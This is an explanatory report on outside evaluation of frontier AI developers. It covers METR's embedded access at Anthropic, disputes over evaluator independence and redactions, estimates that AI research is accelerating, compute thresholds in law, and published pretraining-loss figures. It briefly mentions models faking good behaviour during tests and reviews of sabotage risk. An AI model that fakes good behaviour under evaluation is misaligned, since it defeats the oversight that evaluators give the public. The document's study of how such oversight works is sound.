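Most private evaluators work on the developer's terms, and those terms have changed quickly. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it worked from the report alone. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

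Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Expertise includes knowing how tests go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour. To be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Сизов reports that six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what Anthropic removed, so readers can learn that something important is missing. They could not have known this under a silent veto.

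Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

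*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The money alone may not compromise Accenture much. Even if the firm received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A bigger concern is that Accenture makes its money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading supplier could hurt that business.

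An open letter published on the same day as the Accenture deal proposed a stricter test. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. They should control what they write, and their funding should be secure even if their findings are unflattering. The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator, but not to tie the payment to the findings.

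### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, worth millions of dollars by Gyges's estimate. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

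Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

METR's record partly answers the charge about independence. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's February case inadequate, which shows that METR can criticise Anthropic, though not that it does so whenever it should. METR's ties also matter less for some claims than for others. A friendly evaluator can count correct answers as accurately as a hostile one, but it has more room to be generous when judging whether a risk is "very low".

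Hiring more evaluators would add limited assurance if they are not independent of one another. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and board members. If they also share assumptions, agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States.

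The complaint about staff is hard to answer for upper-bound claims. Six people can check a benchmark score or follow up a particular statement, but they can't keep track of everything that thousands of employees build. Gyges wrote the complaint about power a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and an evaluator that can publish freely has some power. Outsiders would notice if Anthropic expelled METR, but if Anthropic became slower to answer questions, they would know only if METR told them. METR still can't force Anthropic to produce a document, as a regulator with legal powers could.

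### Evidence before verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that even a perfectly independent evaluator would lack a standard to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether people might lose control of an AI system. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

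Publication would let other developers copy safety methods that work, and let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, help set the standards. It would also make lazy or overly friendly evaluators much easier to spot, because nobody can tell whether an evaluator investigated carefully if it announces only that a risk is low, without publishing its evidence and methods. Cotra gives the example of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which explained its methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code.

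Brundage and colleagues argue that the public will always need someone to examine the relevant details in private and report a conclusion, because many of those details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. METR ran into this difficulty with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

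The lack of a standard matters less for narrow claims about capability. An evaluator can confirm that a model answered 164 of 200 chemistry questions without any theory of what makes AI safe, and another evaluator can then repeat the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeating the test as necessary as access. Cotra's argument applies fully to a claim that a model can't yet automate AI research, because experts don't agree on which tests would settle it. Two careful evaluators could reach opposite verdicts from the same results, and readers who had only the verdicts could not tell why.

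## What did METR learn from eleven weeks inside Anthropic?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI had contributed to any speed-up. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that AI was the main reason. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR for much of this.

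### Records and interviews, but no models

According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations.

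*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. The list doesn't mention use of the models themselves, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased ones. On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", but that appears to have been a separate arrangement, with narrower rights to redact.

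METR therefore analysed Anthropic's scores without measuring the models itself. If Anthropic had understated every model's score by five points, the rate of improvement would be unchanged. But if its engineers got better at elicitation during 2026, the scores would have risen faster than the models improved. METR also relied on Anthropic to list its internal models, although it could have learned of an omitted model through the interviews.

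### From scores to a growth rate

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In an invented example, the best score rises from 130 to 149 in the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025, which is one point a month. It then rises 22.8 points in the next twelve months, which is 1.9 points a month.

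Brinsa reports that METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts released models on the same timeline as unreleased ones, which have no release date to plot. If an analyst dated old models by their release and new ones by their first internal use, the newest points would move earlier and recent progress would look too fast.

The unreleased models also help to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. In the invented example, one jump of 8 points on top of the usual 12 would make 20 points in a year, or 1.7 times the old rate, even if progress was no faster than usual before and after the jump. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku model had given a figure of about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks that someone with only the public models could still have argued for a single jump with Mythos. After a jump, scores should climb at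 the old rate from a higher level. The newer internal models' scores kept climbing faster than that, and adding them raised the estimate to about 1.9.

Epoch AI tests for acceleration similarly, by comparing a straight line with a line that bends once and with several kinds of curve. It decides whether to include the bend using a statistical criterion that penalises complexity.

METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

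The assumption matters because AECI has no natural unit. A statistician has to decide how much harder the hardest tasks are than the moderately hard ones. If they instead counted each point above 149 as half a point, the later rate in the example would fall from 1.9 points a month to 0.95. The acceleration would disappear, although every model would still solve the same tasks.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the wider comparison misleading. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look impressive.

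The benchmark data alone are therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up. METR also used the evidence that Anthropic removed to reach its overall judgement of "around twice". Most but not all of the team agreed with that judgement, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

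The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress has doubled, the increase equals the old rate, with AI contributing 0.8 of that and everything else 0.2. Without AI, the models would be improving at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. A company in that position could truthfully say both that its rate of progress has doubled and that AI's contribution is still less than a doubling.

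METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text.

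### Twelve times faster at work

Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much AI helped them. Their average estimate in October, Brinsa reports, was that Anthropic's best internal model let them do their jobs about 12 times as fast. METR considered this very loose evidence, and had warned in the spring that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

The poll also measures something other than research progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the chips to run it, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

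Cotra worked out how large the gain in researchers' speed would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well the developer's methods use that compute. If each supplied half of the old growth, and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
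2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing time for experiments. If the two matter equally, four times as much work with the same experiments yields only twice the improvement. The required gain in work is therefore the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so after months of faster progress each new improvement takes more work. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

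On this reasoning, staff could be 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. The close match between 10 and 12 is weak support for either number. If researchers' work counted for a third of the second step instead of half, that step would give 8 to 27 times.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, if a line of code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this analysis.

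### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| Question | What METR could tell the public | What stayed hidden |
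|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI trend, with its intervals | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Why? | Perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, and none from faster growth in training compute | Most of the reasons for crediting AI |
| Could it speed up further? | METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it | Details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts |

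METR warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Another evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

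The argument is a plausible reason not to publish the evidence, because rivals would want details of how Anthropic improves its methods, and faster rivals could make the whole industry less safe. It is a weaker reason for keeping the evidence from everyone. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of the report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the difficulty of verifying them a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. A committee that kept the report secret would not speed up anyone's research,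 so Anthropic would need another reason to refuse, such as the risk of a leak.

### A dropped check and a job offer

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic expected a bad one. They know about the check only because METR mentioned it. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected.

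One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The safeguard is sensible, but one person can have a lot of influence in such a small team. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred, since fast progress attracts investors but worries regulators, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

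METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect the access companies give it in future.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August with the private version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the public version, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, and that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic publicly described a speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

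The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

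The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess. But someone who read only that statement could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.4, and would not have known that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR could point out what the wording omitted because it had both versions. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November, which suggests that the number was never especially sensitive and could have appeared in August.

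The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

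Cotra thinks the November assessment shows the threshold has been crossed. That conclusion needs some caution because METR's baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would be 1.6 under the policy's measure.

### From small redactions to large ones

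METR's October 2025 review examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR had the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and answers from staff. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions in that review on four points: what kind of material they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced secrecy and openness fairly, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions fairly small and justified. METR also got Anthropic to disclose a little more about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and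 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and found the evidence generally clear.

METR's May 2026 review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The section had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A report without marked redactions can be harder for the public to assess than one with them, because readers can't see where something is missing.

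METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked how AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated, and recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of progress. METR was measuring this speedup itself six months later.

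In its spring report on four companies, METR could still vouch that, except where noted, the redactions did not affect its conclusions. By November, most of the best evidence was secret. METR had moved from checking written arguments about risk to examining how Anthropic improves its models. Information about that is much more useful to a competitor, so the change may not mean that Anthropic had become more secretive.

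### What Anthropic had not already said

The public already knew that Anthropic was speeding up. Besides the figure of 1.7 for Haiku, Mowshowitz mentions an estimate of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before METR's report. METR added an analysis by people with less reason than Anthropic to slant the answer. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm an existing belief.

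The public also learned that scores from unreleased models supported a lasting change, and that in August Anthropic had privately considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Anthropic could have published both facts itself, but readers would have had more reason to wonder which other models or estimates it had left out. Readers still have little evidence about the cause of the acceleration beyond METR's judgement and Anthropic's agreement with it. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

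## What do compute and training figures reveal about capability?

Within a month of METR's November report, OpenAI and Anthropic both published how well their models, including some unreleased ones, predict text after pretraining. Developers had long kept this figure secret. Lawmakers, meanwhile, had based their rules on training compute. A developer knows both figures before any customer can use the model, and both are more definite than a general claim about ability. But compute measures the effort put into training rather than the resulting ability, and the prediction figure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

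### Two ways to estimate training compute

An outsider who knows how many weights a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute by assuming six operations per weight for each token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the estimate should include only these active weights. For Llama 4 Maverick, an estimate based on all the weights would be more than 20 times too high.

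Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so outsiders often start from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

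10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Modest errors in these inputs compound. With 30% utilisation and 70 days the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, and with 50% and 110 days it would be 4.8 × 10²⁶. The total also depends on the number format. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations at 8-bit precision in the same 90 days.

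### What the law asks about compute

In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the theoretical speed of the 100,000 chips above, also had to report its location and computing power. These duties applied whether or not a model was released. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

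The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. The run in the example would pass 10²⁵ on its third day and 10²⁶ on its 29th, so a regulator could hear of it long before training ended. It is less clear whether the Act covers a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper note that it covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. They add that the detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer places it on the market.

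California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that cross it must report on risk, including the risk from internal use, but they don't have to report the compute figure itself. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What developers must report about compute | Internal models |
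|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | Current and planned training, and the size of large clusters | Covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | That a model has reached the threshold or will reach it | Probably covered in part |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No figure | Covered |

In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. California's law covers a developer with even one model above its threshold, but the duties for "frontier models" do not apply to that developer's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

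### Who could check a compute figure

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can often confirm that a developer had enough hardware for the training run it describes. But they usually can't see what the chips were calculating. Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's chips in Google's data centres, so its provider isn't an outsider.

Chip makers' sales records put an upper limit on the computing power a company owns, but they don't include chips it rents. Electricity use is a rough check on whether the chips were running. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts and use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. An electricity company could confirm that total, but not whether the chips had trained one model, trained ten or answered customers' questions.

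Spending gives a looser upper limit on the size of a training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 billion would pay for 4 billion chip-hours. The run in the example takes 216 million chip-hours, or about 5% of that. An outsider who saw the accounts would know that Anthropic could afford many such runs, but not whether it had done one.

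A more precise check would need help from the chips themselves. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows where each one fits into a run it has declared.
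4. The inspectors repeat a few short stretches of training and check that they arrive at the next saved version.

If an undeclared run accounted for 1% of the recorded hashes, a sample of 300 would include at least one hash from that run 95% of the time. Inspectors would then catch the developer after repeating only a small fraction of the training. However, the scheme depends on inspectors knowing where all the chips are, and locating them is also the main difficulty in using compute accounts to look for hidden models.

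### How good are outside estimates?

McCandlish's disclosure offers a rare test of outside estimates, and at least one well-informed estimate was probably much too high. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he concluded that several of them had probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make his estimate at least three times too high for those models.

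Nesov's revision shows why such estimates are fragile. The original figure assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens of training data per weight. The new one assumes about 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight. Under the rule of six, compute falls from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the original, although the network is only about a third smaller. The drop is this large because the number of tokens per weight is halved and there are also fewer weights to multiply it by. Nesov had chosen the original size partly to match estimates of Anthropic's profit margins. A smaller network also matched them once Nesov assumed that the chips worked less efficiently.

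This is only one case, and McCandlish did not list which models were below 10²⁶. Nesov thinks the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Still, an outside estimate made without leaked or published details could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is enough to misjudge whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

### Why equal compute can give unequal ability

Even an exact compute figure would leave a wide range of possible abilities, mostly because training methods keep improving. The AI company Magic reported in September that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That run used about half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, which would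 be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the EU threshold. It reported that this model predicted text better than any public open-weight model. These are the company's own figures, and they cover text prediction, not practical tasks.

How much compute a better method saves can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An outsider who tested that design on a small model would badly underestimate what a frontier developer could do with it.

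Distillation can leave most of the compute behind a model's capability out of its training total. If a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model and then 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a small one on its answers, the small model benefits from both runs, but its own training total may include only the second.

Reinforcement learning and the computing time a model uses on a task also affect what it can do, and their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers started to use more of both. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind.

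According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A company's total compute may therefore be a better guide to its rate of progress than the size of its largest run.

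### Compute spent on internal use

How a developer divides its computing power is another clue to its models' capability. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish the share of their internal inference (running trained models for their own work) that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. They also suggest that a shift of compute and staff towards internal use can indicate how quickly a company is automating its research.

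Either share is hard to interpret on its own. If a company uses 20% of its inference compute internally and customers then halve their use, the internal share rises to 33% even though internal use has not changed. Charnock and colleagues count a public model as internally deployed when staff use it to write training code, so their figure could be close to 100% at a company with no unreleased model in wide use. A separate share for unreleased models would be more informative.

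Reporting internal compute use over time would also reveal more to rivals. A sudden rise might mean that a new model had turned out well, or that the company had decided to put research ahead of sales. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures, or giving the details only to regulators and to outsiders bound by confidentiality. For example, a company could set its internal use in January at 100 and report 180 in June. This would show the growth without disclosing the number of chips, though competitors could still see when the growth began.

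### What loss measures

The figure that OpenAI published on 22 November is called loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 2.3 for 10%. The tester then averages the loss over every token in a text that the developer kept out of training.

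Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.904 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and one with a loss of 0.732 as if among 2.1. Loss also determines how far a model can compress a text, because predictable tokens need fewer bits. If both models split the text into the same tokens, the one with a loss of 0.732 could store it in 19% less space than the other.

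*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. That makes the disclosure more credible than an ordinary boast, though a company proud of its progress would be less reluctant to show competitors where it stands.

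Loss is useful for judging unreleased models because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and months before any release. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan published the article on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's, and gave Anthropic's own record in return.

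### Seven times faster

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and one unreleased model, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

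METR left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it. The unreleased model's loss was 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. That difference of 0.029 equals about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate, or sixteen months at the old rate. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. If the recent trend continued from the unreleased model, OpenAI would reach that range between February and late March 2027.

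That forecast assumes that loss and ability change together, but often they have not. The table lists losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), as 机器之心 reports them from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
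| OpenAI's unreleased model, November | 0.732 | Not known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so an outsider who knew only the losses would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

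In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So even if the loss of a developer's models stopped falling, their capability might keep improving at about half the usual speed. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

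Anthropic's figures are more useful for estimating a capability gap because they include test scores for unreleased models. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, and past releases had suggested a gap of 3 to 8 points. Kaplan also confirmed that the model with the lowest loss was the strongest one deployed inside Anthropic. This comes close to setting an upper bound on the company's capabilities, but it wouldn't cover a stronger model that staff had not started using.

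### What outsiders cannot check about loss

The two companies' losses are not comparable. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which Anthropic presumably doesn't have, so Anthropic's lower loss (0.225 against 0.732) does not mean that its model predicts better. Even within one company, a change in how models divide text into tokens can distort the trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 11% with no change in the model's ability to predict. This could explain some of the apparent standstill before 2026.

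The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in 2026 is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Newer models might also do better on that sample because their training data included more recent code that resembles it, or accidentally included copies of some of it. The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the bend is purely an artefact, although outsiders can't inspect either company's test text.

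A developer could deliberately make its model's loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this that need not harm the finished model, such as changing how training slows down at the end or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing, whereas it would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its test scores. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak, though a low loss on text the model has never seen is good evidence that pretraining went well.

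An evaluator inside the company could settle some of these doubts quickly by measuring the model's loss on the evaluator's own text, written after the model's training data ended. This takes about two operations per active weight for each token. For a model with 500 billion active weights and a sample of 10 million tokens, the total is 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one of the chips in the earlier example. The evaluator could run the same text through several of the company's models and publish the differences in loss without publishing the text.

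## What must developers tell governments about models they use only internally?

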